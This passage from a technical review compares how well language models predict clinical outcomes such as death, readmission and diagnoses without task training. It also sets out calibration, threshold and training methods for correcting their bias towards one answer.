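| Task and patients | Study | Model | Prevalence | Recall | Specificity | AUC | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital, kidney failure | Shah-Mohammadi and colleagues, 2026 | GPT-4o | 50% | 93% | 13% | 0.53* | Yes |
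| Death in hospital, 435 with brain haemorrhage | Kuo and colleagues, 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant | 20% | 97% | 56% | 0.87 | Yes |
| Death within 90 days, cancer, first wording | Zhan and colleagues, 2026 | Qwen3-8B | 16% | nearly 100% | about 37% | 0.83 | Yes |
| The same, clearer wording | Zhan and colleagues, 2026 | Qwen3-8B | 16% | about 85% | about 73% | 0.86 | Slightly yes |
| Death in hospital, 200 sets of first-day notes | Zhu and colleagues, 2026 | DeepSeek-R1 | 10% | – | – | 0.91 | – |
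| Death in hospital, New York notes | Jiang and colleagues, 2026 | DeepSeek R1 | – | – | – | 0.94 | – |
| Admission, 221 emergency patients, least input | Yıldırım and colleagues, 2025 | GPT-4o | 78% | 77% | 56% | 0.67* | Yes |
| The same, fullest input | Yıldırım and colleagues, 2025 | GPT-4o | 78% | 92% | 21% | 0.56* | Yes |
| Readmission, 1,079 patients | Chen and colleagues, 2024 | Llama3-8B | 7% | 100% | 0% | 0.43 | Yes |
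| The same | Chen and colleagues, 2024 | InternLM2.5-7B | 7% | 0% | 100% | 0.46 | No |
| Readmission, 200 discharge summaries | Zhu and colleagues, 2026 | GPT-5 | 27% | – | – | 0.86 | – |
| Readmission and three other hospital tasks | Jiang and colleagues, 2026 | DeepSeek R1 | – | – | – | 0.60–0.71 | – |
| Future diabetes, 291 patients | Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2025 | GPT-4o | 51% | 23% | 92% | 0.58* | No |
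| Future diabetes, 712 patients | Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2025 | Llama3.1-8B | 50% | 54% | 60% | 0.57* | Balanced |
| Diagnosis in intensive care | Yu and colleagues, 2026 | GPT-4o | varies | 50% | 85% | 0.83 | No |
| The same | Yu and colleagues, 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | varies | 35% | 75% | 0.55* | No |
| 109 psychiatric concepts, 358 notes | Frydman-Gani and colleagues, 2026 | Aya-23-8B | varies | 89% | – (precision 13%) | – | Yes |
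| The same | Frydman-Gani and colleagues, 2026 | Mistral-small | varies | 76% | – (precision 57%) | – | Yes |

(The recall and specificity for Zhan and colleagues are estimates from their accuracy, the death rate and the share of patients predicted to die.)

GPT-4o tended to answer "yes" when asked about the severity of an ill patient's condition and "no" when asked whether a particular disease applied. Perhaps models overestimate how ill sick patients are, and rate any one diagnosis as unlikely because there are hundreds of possible ones. The Spanish results don't fit this explanation well, because those models also had to check for one item among many but answered "yes" too often. Testers should therefore plan for bias towards either answer.

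### More information, more admissions

Yıldırım and colleagues used the records of 221 adults who had seen a lung specialist and had a chest scan in a Turkish emergency department. Doctors had admitted 173 of them. GPT-4o first received age, sex, oxygen saturation, home oxygen use and blood gases. A second prompt added four blood tests, and a third also added the scan findings. The bottom row of the table shows what a rule that admits everyone would score:

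| Input | Patients GPT-4o would admit | Recall | Specificity | Accuracy | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic measurements | 154 | 76.9% | 56.2% | 72.4% | 0.813 | 0.67 |
| Plus blood tests | 179 | 86.1% | 37.5% | 75.6% | 0.847 | 0.62 |
| Plus scan findings | 197 | 91.9% | 20.8% | 76.5% | 0.859 | 0.56 |
| Always admit | 221 | 100% | 0% | 78.3% | 0.878 | 0.50 |

Accuracy and F1 rose with each addition, while balanced accuracy fell. GPT-4o was getting closer to admitting everyone, and in this group, admitting everyone would score higher on both accuracy and F1 than any of the three versions. Yıldırım and colleagues describe the changes in accuracy as statistically non-significant improvements and acknowledge that GPT-4o admitted too many patients. The loss of specificity is harder to attribute to chance. Although only 48 patients were discharged, the 95% Wilson interval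 for specificity fell from 42–69% with the basic measurements to 12–34% with the fullest input.

None of the four blood tests differed significantly between the patients whom doctors sent home, to a ward or to intensive care, so the results offered little help in telling these groups apart. Yet GPT-4o predicted admission for 25 more patients when it was given them. A plausible reason is that many kinds of illness cause abnormal results, and each abnormal result makes admission seem more appropriate. Without scores, it is impossible to tell whether GPT-4o ranked the patients less accurately or just had a lower threshold for predicting admission.

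GPT-4o predicted admission for every patient whose oxygen saturation was below 80%. Its accuracy in that subgroup was 92.9%, which is the share whom doctors had admitted. It also predicted intensive care too often. Given the basic measurements, it predicted intensive care for 56 patients, including 15 of the 20 whom doctors had sent there. Its accuracy was 79%, while never predicting intensive care would have been 91% accurate.

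Some of GPT-4o's "errors" may have been reasonable, because the prompt asked for the most appropriate decision but the answers were scored against what the doctors did. Of the 38 patients whom doctors discharged but GPT-4o would have admitted when given the fullest input, 11 came back within 14 days. That figure would be more informative if compared with the return rate among discharged patients whom GPT-4o would also have discharged.

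### Finding diagnoses and symptoms

In SUP-MIMIC, all 13 models lean the opposite way. Yu and colleagues gave each model 448 measurements from a patient's first 24 hours in intensive care and asked about one of 200 diagnoses. The basic task presents one patient at a time. The second pairs a patient who has the diagnosis with a similar patient who does not, and the third pairs two patients who share a diagnosis but have very different measurements.

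The pairs in the second task are useful because a constant answer is right for only one patient in each pair. Tossing a coin for each patient would get both right in 25% of pairs. GPT-4o got both right in 37% of pairs, the best result, and five of the 13 models fell below 25%. In the third task every patient has the diagnosis, so accuracy equals recall. It ranged from 16% for Mistral-7B to 53% for DeepSeek-V3.

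Some of these figures are inconsistent. Mistral-7B reportedly got both patients right in 28% of the third task's pairs, which would require an accuracy of at least 28%, but its accuracy on that task was 16%. On the basic task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an accuracy of 27%, below both its recall (35%) and its specificity (75%). Accuracy must lie between recall and specificity if all three describe the same patients, so the recall and specificity probably pool several tasks.

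The results on the basic task are also hard to reconcile with Yu and colleagues' remark that answering "no" improves a model's score when diagnoses are rare. GPT-4o correctly answered "no" for 85% of patients without the disease, so if most patients had been free of it, the model's accuracy should have been far above 48%. The lean towards "no" appears in every model and is probably real, but its exact size is much less certain.

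Part of the low recall may also be unavoidable, because the measurements come from the first day while the diagnosis codes cover the whole stay. A patient who developed pneumonia on day four counts as a missed case even if nothing pointed to pneumonia on day one.

Frydman-Gani and colleagues gave models a task that should be easier, because the evidence was in the text. Two clinicians had read notes from a Colombian hospital and marked which symptoms and other psychiatric concepts each one mentioned. The models answered a separate question about each concept for each note. All 11 models had higher zero-shot recall than precision. Precision, averaged over the concepts, was 57% at best, so even the most precise model was often wrong when it answered "yes". Aya-23-8B and Mistral-7B found nearly nine in ten mentions, but their precision was only 13% and 14%.

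An older system that searches for fixed patterns of words beat every zero-shot model, with an average F1 of 0.85 against 0.60 for the best zero-shot model. Adding up to five example phrases to the prompt helped most models, but it made Mistral-nemo answer "yes" far more often. Its recall rose from 53% to 88%, while its precision fell from 49% to 26%. The reason may be majority label bias, a model's tendency to repeat the most common answer in its examples, since all the example phrases expressed the symptom.

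### Readmission and other hospital outcomes

Jiang and colleagues report the most discouraging results. The near-chance AUCs come from their own models, Lang1, before any training on the tasks, so they are weak evidence about commercial chatbots. Finished models did better, though often only slightly. GPT-4o's AUC averaged 0.595 over five tasks and ranged from 0.494 to 0.698. Its AUC for predicting death was therefore at most 0.698, far below DeepSeek R1's 0.94. Jiang and colleagues estimated GPT-4o's probabilities by repeated sampling, which produces coarse scores and may have lowered its AUCs.

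The notes contained useful information, because the one-billion-parameter version of Lang1 averaged 0.852 after training on labelled patients. DeepSeek R1, which is 671 times larger, averaged 0.725 without such training.

ClinicRealm (Zhu et al.) reports much higher AUCs for predicting readmission from discharge summaries than the other studies do, at 0.86 for GPT-5 and 0.88 for o3-mini-high. The test set had 53 readmissions among 200 patients, which gives the higher figure a 95% interval of roughly 0.81 to 0.94, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap. ClinicRealm counts deaths after discharge as readmissions, which may explain some of it. The hospitals and patients also differ.

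Another reason for caution is that five clinicians rated the best model's explanations for readmission at 2.8 out of 5 for accuracy and safety, the lowest score of the four tasks they judged. The model may have ranked patients using information that its explanations left out. GPT-5's AUC also fell to 0.66 when the model received measurements instead of the summaries, and to 0.74 when it received both.

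### Comparisons with trained models

Using notes from the first 24 hours in hospital, DeepSeek-R1 (AUC 0.908) and GPT-5 (0.898) predicted death better than GatorTron (0.880), a smaller clinical language model that Zhu and colleagues had trained on the task. This is a good result for zero-shot models on a real forecasting task. But the test set contained only 20 deaths, which gives an AUC near 0.90 a standard error of about 0.05, so the order of the three models could easily change with other patients.

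The best-known comparison in ClinicRealm uses measurements instead of notes to predict death in hospital. GPT-4o reached an AUC of 0.860, while AdaCare, the best of the conventional models trained on ten patients, reached 0.800. That GPT-4o prompt used in-context learning, which normally means adding worked examples. Without it, GPT-4o scored 0.762, below AdaCare. GPT-5 scored 0.81.

This test set included 17 deaths. An earlier version of the study by Zhu and colleagues reports standard deviations of 0.039 for GPT-4o's score of 0.860 and 0.063 for AdaCare's 0.800, so even that gap could be due to chance. The data also covered the whole stay, including the last measurements before death, and Zhu and colleagues classify the task as retrospective.

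With full training data, AdaCare rose to 0.943 and the other neural networks to at least 0.918. GPT-4o scored well below them but above fully trained XGBoost (0.646) and CatBoost (0.712). Beating those two is little evidence of GPT-4o's ability, because both did surprisingly badly here, scoring more than 0.20 below the networks.

On ClinicRealm's COVID-19 data from Wuhan, training on ten patients was enough for CatBoost to reach 0.994, and no language model matched that score.

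Bigan and Dufour (2026), in *Performance of Large Language Models vs Conventional Machine Learning*, studied small datasets more systematically. They put data from 10, 20 or 50 patients with known outcomes in the prompt, so this is not zero-shot classification, and trained conventional models on the same patients. The tasks were to predict death from sepsis, to predict the spread of stomach cancer to lymph nodes, and to tell two types of leukaemia apart. They ran each test on 400 other patients and repeated it with nine different training groups.

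GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B did better on average when there were fewer than 50 examples. With ten examples, their AUCs were between 0.78 and 0.94. The models lost this advantage when Bigan and Dufour replaced names such as "creatinine" with codes and removed the units, leaving only numerical patterns. The advantage evidently depended on prior medical knowledge about the measurements.

However, a logistic regression trained on ten patients is a weak baseline. About 16% of the sepsis patients died, so a training group of ten contained one or two deaths, too few for the model to learn much. Both authors work for the company TinyPred, so a replication by others would be useful.

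Models trained on enough local data usually outperform zero-shot large language models. Brown, Yan and colleagues (2025) reached that conclusion from health records in *Large language models are less effective at clinical prediction tasks*. *Large language models versus classical machine learning performance in COVID-19 mortality prediction* (2025) reports that zero-shot performance was moderate, further training improved it, and conventional models performed best.

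### What separates good results from bad

Performance seems to depend most on the outcome. Most of the high AUCs are for death and most of the low ones are for readmission, often with the same model. Whether the task is extraction or prediction explains less than one might expect, since the Spanish models did badly at extraction while several models predicted death well.

Larger models do better in some comparisons but not in others. In SUP-MIMIC, going from the 7-billion to the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 raised recall from 30% to 45% and specificity from 71% to 82%. But HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, a small medical model, came close to GPT-4o, and in ClinicRealm the even smaller Gemma-3-4B beat GPT-4o at predicting both death and readmission from discharge summaries. Small models do seem prone to near-zero recall. The clearest cases, in readmission, diabetes and kidney disease, all come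 from models with eight billion parameters or fewer.

Newer models don't necessarily perform better either. In SUP-MIMIC, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a lower balanced accuracy than the much older GPT-3.5 (0.55 against 0.57). The newest model in the table is GPT-5.3 Instant, which Kuo and colleagues used in March 2026. Much of the evidence concerns GPT-4o, which was released in 2024, and none of it covers a model released in late 2026, so anyone who wants to use a current model will have to test it.

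Reasoning has mixed effects. The earlier version of ClinicRealm allows a comparison between DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length, and DeepSeek-V3, which does not:

| Task | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Death, from measurements | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| Readmission, from measurements | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| Death, from discharge summaries | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Readmission, from discharge summaries | 0.87 | 0.58 |

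The last row shows a collapse, which Zhu and colleagues do not explain. If the model's reasoning produced near-certain predictions for most patients, many of them would have tied scores, which could lower the AUC. Nobody has checked whether that happened here.

Precision is higher when the outcome is common in the test set. In the kidney-failure study, where half the patients died, GPT-4o's precision was about 52%. With the same recall and specificity, it would be 11% if 10% had died. In the Turkish study, precision was 81% with the fullest input, but it would fall to about 28% in a department that admits a quarter of its patients.

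Small test sets also limit what researchers can learn from the errors. Clinicians in the ClinicRealm study reviewed 100 predictions, of which 60 were false positives and one was a false negative. This imbalance may reflect a tendency to predict "yes", although the cases may not have been a random sample. Zhu and colleagues had only one patient on which to base their conclusion that flawed reasoning characterises false negatives.

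Exposure to public data is the hardest factor to judge. Many of these studies use MIMIC, which researchers have shared and written about for years, so a model's training data may include parts of it. Jiang and colleagues used private notes from 2024, which are very unlikely to be in the training data, and found mostly weak results, although DeepSeek R1 predicted death very well from the same notes. Bigan and Dufour chose datasets published after their models' training data ended and found AUCs of at least 0.78 when the models were given examples. Memorised records therefore cannot account for all the good results. Testing one model with one prompt on both MIMIC and a private cohort, with the outcome defined in the same way, would show how much memorisation contributes.

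## Correcting one-class prediction: thresholds, recalibration and training

When a model gives nearly every patient the same label, some remedies shift or stretch its scores. They change the labels but keep the patients in the same order, so the AUC stays the same. Other remedies give the model new information about patients and outcomes, which can change the order for better or worse. The choice depends largely on how many patients with known outcomes a hospital has:

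| Remedy | Labelled patients needed | Effect on ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract the answer to an empty record | None | None |
| Subtract the average over a batch | None | None within a batch |
| Choose a new threshold | A few hundred | None |
| Logistic recalibration | A few hundred | None if the slope is positive |
| Examples in the prompt | A handful, or hundreds to search through | Can improve or worsen it |
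| Classifier trained on embeddings | Hundreds or more | Can improve it |
| Fine-tuning | Usually thousands | Can improve it |

The numbers are rough. For a rare outcome, the number of patients who had it matters more than the total.

### Subtracting the answer to an empty record

Contextual calibration, the method that Zhao and colleagues proposed, uses the model's answer to an empty record to estimate its label bias. The researcher sends the usual prompt without any patient information, then divides each answer's probability by the probability it had for the empty record. The two results are rescaled to add up to 1. In log-odds, this is a subtraction:

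corrected log-odds = log-odds for the record − log-odds for the empty record

Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 5% for the empty record and 20% for a patient. Dividing the patient's probabilities by the empty record's gives 0.20 / 0.05 = 4 for "yes" and 0.80 / 0.95 = 0.84 for "no", so the corrected score is 4 / (4 + 0.84), or 83%. A patient with an original score of 3% gets a corrected score of 37%. With two possible answers, this correction classifies patients the same way as lowering the threshold from 50% to 5%.

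Zhao and colleagues corrected predictions using the average probabilities from three empty inputs ("N/A", a mask marker and a blank), which raised the accuracy of GPT-2 and GPT-3 by up to 30 percentage points. But empty inputs can introduce their own bias. In *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (2023), Fei and colleagues found that correcting GPT-J with "N/A" pushed it towards positive answers on sentiment tasks. Replacing "N/A" with a single random English word improved its overall performance. Longer texts also needed longer random texts, so "N/A" may be a poor substitute for a 3,000-token discharge summary.

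The method can fail badly when the prompt contains two texts to compare. *Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2023) tested it on judging whether a sentence answers a question, and the accuracy of Google's PaLM 2-S fell from 81% to 57%. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the model treated "N/A" as a good match for "N/A", and so classified the empty input as a clear "yes". A prompt for judging whether today's note shows deterioration since yesterday's could have the same problem.

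For rare outcomes there is a more basic objection. The correction assumes that an unbiased model would give an empty record a 50% chance of "yes". *LAMPO* (2024) points out that this is unreasonable for tasks such as detecting hate speech, where "not hateful" is a sensible answer to an empty text. Likewise, if 10% of patients die, the sensible risk for an unknown patient is 10%. A researcher who knows the prevalence can add its log-odds back:

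corrected log-odds = log-odds for the record − log-odds for the empty record + log-odds of the prevalence

The patient with an original score of 20% then has a risk of 35%. That is more believable than 83%, but it is below 50%, so the label is still "no" unless the researcher also lowers the threshold.

### Subtracting the average over a batch

Batch calibration replaces the empty record with real ones. The researcher scores a batch of patients, whose outcomes can be unknown, and subtracts the average:

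corrected log-odds = log-odds for the record − average log-odds in the batch

For example, the calibrated model from the earlier cohort gave 800 patients a risk of 2% (log-odds −3.89) and 200 patients a risk of 42% (log-odds −0.32), and answered "no" for all of them. Subtracting the average log-odds of −3.18 gives the low-risk patients −0.71 and the high-risk patients 2.86, so the model now flags the 200 high-risk patients, who include 84 of the 100 who died. The AUC is still 0.86, but the scores become 33% and 95% and can no longer be read as risks.

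Zhou and colleagues compared the methods on 13 language tasks, with one example per class in the prompt. PaLM 2-S averaged 66.2% accuracy without correction, 62.4% with contextual calibration and 74.4% with batch calibration. Batch calibration needed about ten unlabelled texts to give a strong result. Zhou and colleagues also describe a version that keeps a running average, updated with each new batch, which would suit a hospital that scores patients at discharge.

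Liusie, Manakul and Gales (2023) proposed a related method called prior matching in *Mitigating Word Bias in Zero-shot Prompt-based Classifiers*. It multiplies the probability of each answer by a weight and rescales the results to add up to 1, choosing the weights so that the average probability of each class equals its assumed prevalence. They assumed the classes were equally common and tested many combinations of prompt and answer words on FlanT5, an older Google model. For film reviews, prior matching raised average accuracy from 85.4% to 93.1% without using any labels. Choosing the best thresholds with the correct labels would have given 93.5%.

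The film reviews were a favourable test because about half were positive. In a hospital, forcing the model's predictions to match an assumed prevalence can fail for several reasons.

The assumed prevalence may be wrong for the batch. If a researcher assumes that 10% of patients will die and labels 100 of 1,000 patients positive, those labels can cover at most 11% of the deaths in a hospice where 900 die. Batch calibration has a similar weakness, because it removes real differences between groups of patients along with the label bias. A patient with log-odds of −1 gets a corrected score of 88% on a ward where the average is −3, but 27% on a sicker ward where the average is 0. The ranking of patients within each ward stays the same, but the ranking across the hospital may get worse.

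Matching the number of positive labels to the prevalence may be the wrong goal, even when the prevalence is correct. If the calibrated model flags exactly 100 patients because 100 will die, it picks half of the 200 high-risk patients arbitrarily and finds about 42 deaths, compared with 84 if it flags all 200.

Prior matching, which adjusts the model's average probability to match the prevalence, may not change any labels. The calibrated model's average is already 10%, so matching it to the correct prevalence would leave every label at "no".

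Patel, Mohanty and Chaudhary (2026) tested both corrections in *TriCalRAG*, but on computer logs rather than patient data. Two open models, Qwen2.5-14B and Mistral-Small-22B, judged whether short stretches of log showed a fault, and exactly half of the stretches did. Patel and colleagues called a result degenerate if the model reported a fault in fewer than 15% or more than 85% of cases. Of 24 combinations of model, dataset and prompt, 11 were degenerate without correction, 10 after contextual calibration and 12 after batch calibration.

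A model can remain this lopsided after its average score has been subtracted because a few extreme scores can pull the average far from most of the others. If nine patients in ten have log-odds of −1 and the tenth has −11, the average is −2, and subtracting it gives nine in ten a "yes". Subtracting the median would avoid this, but it would label half the patients positive in every batch.

### Choosing a threshold from labelled patients

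Correction involves much less guesswork when outcomes are known. *RBCorr* still subtracts an average, but takes it from a labelled set with equal numbers in each class, so the correction does not depend on how common each class is in the test data. About 100 questions were enough for a stable correction. On one set of reading-comprehension questions, the correction raised the accuracy of the base version of Llama 3.1 8B from 59% to 88%. The instruction-tuned version started at 87% and gained only two points.

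If 10% of a hospital's patients die, building that balanced set would mean checking the outcomes of about 500 patients to find 50 deaths. A correction taken from another model also kept at least 80% of the benefit in only about 10% of cases, and the same was true of a correction taken from another prompt. A hospital therefore has to repeat the work whenever it changes the prompt's wording or the supplier updates the model.

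Choosing a threshold directly is simpler. The researcher runs the final prompt on the development patients and calculates recall, specificity and precision at a range of thresholds. A ward that can telephone 20 of every 100 patients can choose the threshold that flags 20%. Another common choice is the threshold with the highest Youden index, which is recall + specificity − 1. The index weights recall and specificity equally, which may not suit an outcome where a missed case is much worse than a false alarm.

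A few hundred patients allow only a rough estimate of the threshold's performance. Among 300 patients with a 10% death rate, about 30 will die. If the model flags 24 of them at the chosen threshold, recall is 80%, with a 95% Wilson interval of 63% to 90%.

### Recalibrating the scores

To choose a threshold from the harm of each kind of error, the researcher first needs scores that correspond to real risks. Logistic recalibration, also called Platt scaling, fits a logistic regression to the development patients with the model's log-odds as the only input:

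log-odds of the outcome = intercept + slope × model's log-odds

The intercept corrects scores that are too high or too low overall, and the slope corrects scores that are too extreme or too close together. Suppose that a model overestimates the risk of death, and the fitted intercept is −2.9 and the slope 0.8:

| Original score | Original log-odds | Recalibrated risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 5% |
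| 0.86 | 1.82 | 19% |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 68% |

The earlier threshold of 20%, which applies when a missed case is four times as bad as a false alarm, corresponds here to an original score of about 0.87. A negative slope would mean that the model tended to give higher scores to patients who were less likely to have the outcome.

A slope near zero means that the scores contain almost no information about the outcome. Recalibration then gives everyone roughly the average risk, so the model again gives a constant answer. Such a model can look well calibrated, which is why *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), a study of language models used as judges, relies mainly on the Brier score (the average squared error of the probabilities) and log-loss instead of binned calibration error. Researchers should also check the AUC.

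Isotonic regression replaces the straight line with a series of steps that never go down, so it can correct more complicated patterns of error. But it requires estimating more values, and patients on the same step get the same predicted risk, which can alter the AUC slightly. With 30 deaths, the two-parameter version is usually safer.

Recalibration commonly gets worse when the patients change. If only the prevalence has changed, and patients with and without the outcome still have the same distributions of scores, the researcher can adjust the intercept:

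new log-odds = old log-odds + log-odds of the new prevalence − log-odds of the old prevalence

When prevalence falls from 10% to 4%, adjusting for the change lowers a predicted risk of 20% to about 9%. The adjustment does not work if the new hospital's records also differ in ways that affect the model's predictions, for example because the notes are shorter. The researcher then needs labelled patients from the new hospital.

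### A threshold study of brain haemorrhage

Kuo and colleagues show how much the choice of threshold can change a zero-shot model's results. They used data from 1,451 adults with a spontaneous brain haemorrhage who entered intensive care at three hospitals between 2016 and 2021. XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, had been trained on 1,016 of these patients for an earlier study. The other 435 formed the test set, and 86 of them (19.7%) died in hospital.

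Both models received the same 18 facts from admission, including pupil reflexes, coma scores and use of drugs to support blood pressure. In March 2026, Kuo and colleagues entered the test patients' data into ChatGPT's web interface, which then ran GPT-5.3 Instant, and asked for each patient's probability of death. They tried four prompts: zero-shot, with examples, with written reasoning, and with both. All the examples were patients who had died.

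| Classifier | AUC | Recall at 0.5 | Specificity at 0.5 | "Balanced" threshold | Recall | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 0.874 | 0.965 | 0.560 | 0.86 | 0.756 | 0.760 |
| Examples | 0.861 | 0.988 | 0.380 | 0.86 | 0.756 | 0.757 |
| Reasoning | 0.868 | 0.895 | 0.649 | 0.88 | 0.756 | 0.749 |
| Examples and reasoning | 0.864 | 0.895 | 0.671 | 0.74 | 0.744 | 0.757 |
| XGBoost | 0.913 | 0.581 | 0.951 | 0.16 | 0.826 | 0.829 |

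At a threshold of 0.5, the zero-shot model found 83 of the 86 deaths but raised about 154 false alarms. At 0.86, it found 65 deaths and raised 84 false alarms. The higher threshold avoided about 70 false alarms but missed 18 more deaths, which is roughly four false alarms avoided for each additional missed death. If a missed death is more than four times as bad as a false alarm, 0.5 was the better threshold, even though its results look less balanced.

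The examples strengthened the bias towards predicting death. With them, GPT-5.3 Instant predicted death for about 300 of the 435 patients, including 85 of the 86 who died. Kuo and colleagues acknowledge that this may have happened because the examples showed only deaths. The AUC changed little, so the examples mainly raised the scores. XGBoost had the opposite problem, missing 36 deaths at a threshold of 0.5, so a trained model can also need a new threshold.

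Kuo and colleagues ran GPT-5.3 Instant only on the 435 test patients, so they must have chosen its higher thresholds on the same patients they used to measure its performance. This usually makes results look too good, because the best threshold in a sample is partly due to luck. It happens to fall just below the scores of a few patients who died or just above those of a few who survived, and new patients' scores will not line up with it in the same way.

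Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*, measured this optimism with real data. They pooled 44,503 people from 100 studies, about 10% of whom had major depression, and treated them as a complete population. They then drew 1,000 random samples of each of four sizes and chose the threshold with the highest Youden index in each sample:

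| Sample size | Average overestimate of recall (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 100 | 6.4 |
| 200 | 4.9 |
| 500 | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | 1.8 |

Specificity was off by less than one percentage point on average. The best threshold in the whole population was a score of 8, but in samples of 100 the chosen threshold ranged from 2 to 21. When Levis and colleagues fixed the threshold at 8 in advance, the average overestimate almost disappeared.

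The brain haemorrhage study had 435 patients and a fairly large number of deaths, so a similar method might overestimate recall by about two points. The reported thresholds do not maximise the Youden index, although Kuo and colleagues say they derived them from it. For the zero-shot prompt, the index is 0.525 at a threshold of 0.5 and 0.516 at the reported threshold of 0.86. The two prompts with written reasoning also have a higher index at 0.5 than at their reported thresholds. The reported thresholds seem to be the points where recall and specificity are closest.

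That choice should inflate the results less, since it does not select the highest total, but it makes the balance between recall and specificity look more reliable than it is. At a threshold of 0.86, recall in new patients might be 0.70 and specificity 0.80, or the reverse. The small number of deaths is a larger source of uncertainty. With 65 of 86 deaths identified, the 95% Wilson interval for recall is 66% to 83%. Kuo and colleagues could have avoided the threshold problem by running GPT-5.3 Instant on some of the 1,016 training patients and choosing the threshold from those scores. They also did no calibration analysis, so it is unclear what risk a score of 0.86 represents.

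*Developing a high-performance AI model for spontaneous intracerebral hemorrhage mortality prediction*, the 2025 paper that introduced the XGBoost model, also reported AUCs for two scoring systems that intensive-care units already use. APACHE II had an AUC of 0.826 and SOFA 0.788, apparently on the same test patients. GPT-5.3 Instant's AUC of 0.874 is higher than either, so a hospital that has only those scores might benefit from the language model, although XGBoost performed better still.

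### Putting labelled patients in the prompt

Examples can teach a model what the outcome looks like in a particular hospital's records, which can improve the ranking. They can also introduce the biases towards common or recent labels described earlier. A researcher should at least include patients with both outcomes, vary their order, and then choose the threshold again.

Patel and colleagues compared two ways of choosing examples. Using the same two examples every time made both models predict too few faults on two of the four datasets, in one case flagging only 1.6% of logs. The second method, a form of retrieval-augmented generation, searched past logs for the three most similar to the new one and added them to the prompt with their correct labels. When they read the answers from token probabilities, none of the eight combinations of model and dataset was degenerate with this method, compared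 with five of eight with zero-shot prompts.

Retrieval improved accuracy as well as balance. On logs from one supercomputer, F1 was between 0.51 and 0.73 with zero-shot prompts and at least 0.92 with retrieval. Claude Haiku 4.5, tested once on each dataset, also improved on all four, but the cost rose from $0.94 to $2.15 per 1,000 logs. On one dataset it still reported faults in only 17% of cases.

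Computer logs are probably an unusually easy case for retrieval. Logs are repetitive, so a past log that is nearly identical to the new one will often have the same label, which the model can copy. Patel and colleagues excluded the log being classified from the search but could not rule out near-duplicates. But patients with similar records can easily have different outcomes, which may be why adding similar patients lowered the AUC in Zhan and colleagues' cancer study.

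### Training a classifier on the model's embeddings

A hospital with several hundred patients whose outcomes are known can train a small classifier on a language model's embeddings of their records. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the content of a text, and the classifier learns how those numbers relate to the outcome. The language model does not change. Because the classifier learns from real outcomes, this method can improve the ranking of patients by risk.

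In *Predicting Post-Traumatic Epilepsy from Clinical Records using Large Language Model Embeddings*, Cui, Swingle and colleagues (2026) compared this method with zero-shot prompting. They used data from 256 patients, 58 of whom later developed epilepsy, in a study of head injuries at 18 US trauma centres. Most of the information, such as seizures, scan findings, surgery and time in intensive care, came from the first week after the injury.

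Their method had four steps:

1. Write the record as six short paragraphs, one for each type of information.
2. Convert each paragraph into 768 numbers with BioClinical-ModernBERT, a small medical language model.
3. Reduce the combined numbers to 16, to limit the number of chance patterns the classifier could learn.
4. Train XGBoost on these 16 numbers, with a higher penalty for errors on patients who developed epilepsy.

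Cui and colleagues tested the classifiers by five-fold cross-validation, which trains on four fifths of the patients, tests on the rest and repeats this until every patient has been in a test group. They chose not to fine-tune the language model because, with so few cases, it might have memorised the training patients. For the zero-shot comparison, they gave four commercial models the written records and asked for each patient's probability of epilepsy:

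| Method | AUC | AUPRC | Precision at 50% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, zero-shot | 0.589 | 0.294 | 0.39 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, zero-shot | 0.808 | 0.622 | 0.69 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, zero-shot | 0.785 | 0.533 | 0.62 |
| Gemini 3 Fast, zero-shot | 0.871 | 0.644 | 0.77 |
| XGBoost on tabular data | 0.891 | 0.781 | 0.88 |
| XGBoost on embeddings | 0.888 | 0.792 | 0.88 |
| XGBoost on a mix of both | 0.892 | 0.798 | 0.91 |

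Gemini 3 Fast came close to the trained classifiers on AUC but was clearly worse on AUPRC, so it made more errors among the patients it ranked as highest risk. If a clinic monitored enough of the top-ranked patients to include half of the future epilepsy cases, about 23% of those monitored would be false alarms with Gemini 3 Fast and about 9% with the best classifier.

The zero-shot results may understate what the models can do. Cui and colleagues put all 256 patients in one file, one per row, which brings the batching problems described earlier. A chatbot given a spreadsheet may also write a short program that applies the same formula to every row instead of reading each record. Medical ability alone is unlikely to explain the results, since Gemini 3 Fast beat Gemini 3 Pro, and GPT-5.2's AUC rose from 0.589 to 0.808 when it reasoned first. Sending one patient per request would show how much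 the single file affected the results. Kuo and colleagues also submitted all their patients in one batch.

The embeddings added very little. XGBoost had an AUC of 0.891 with the tabular data alone and 0.892 with the best mix of tabular data and embeddings, and the standard deviation between test groups was about 0.04. Even that small gain may be overstated, because Cui and colleagues appear to have chosen which information to embed based on results from the same patients. Larger embedding models did not help either. An eight-billion-parameter version of Qwen had an AUC of 0.875, compared with 0.890 for a Google model with 300 million parameters.

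How the text was divided mattered more. When Cui and colleagues joined the six paragraphs and embedded them as one text, the AUC fell from 0.888 to 0.838. A hospital that embeds whole discharge summaries could lose information in the same way.

### Fine-tuning, and when to use a conventional model

Fine-tuning changes the language model's own weights to fit labelled patients. It can produce large gains when the notes contain useful information that the model has not learned to use, as with Jiang and colleagues' small hospital model and TRIAGE, both discussed in earlier sections. Training achieved little for the classifiers that Yoon and colleagues trained on psychiatric notes, because those notes contained little useful information.

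Training can itself lead to one-class prediction, so researchers commonly penalize missed cases more heavily, as Cui and colleagues did. This tends to push predicted risks above the true ones, so researchers should recalibrate the scores before treating them as probabilities.

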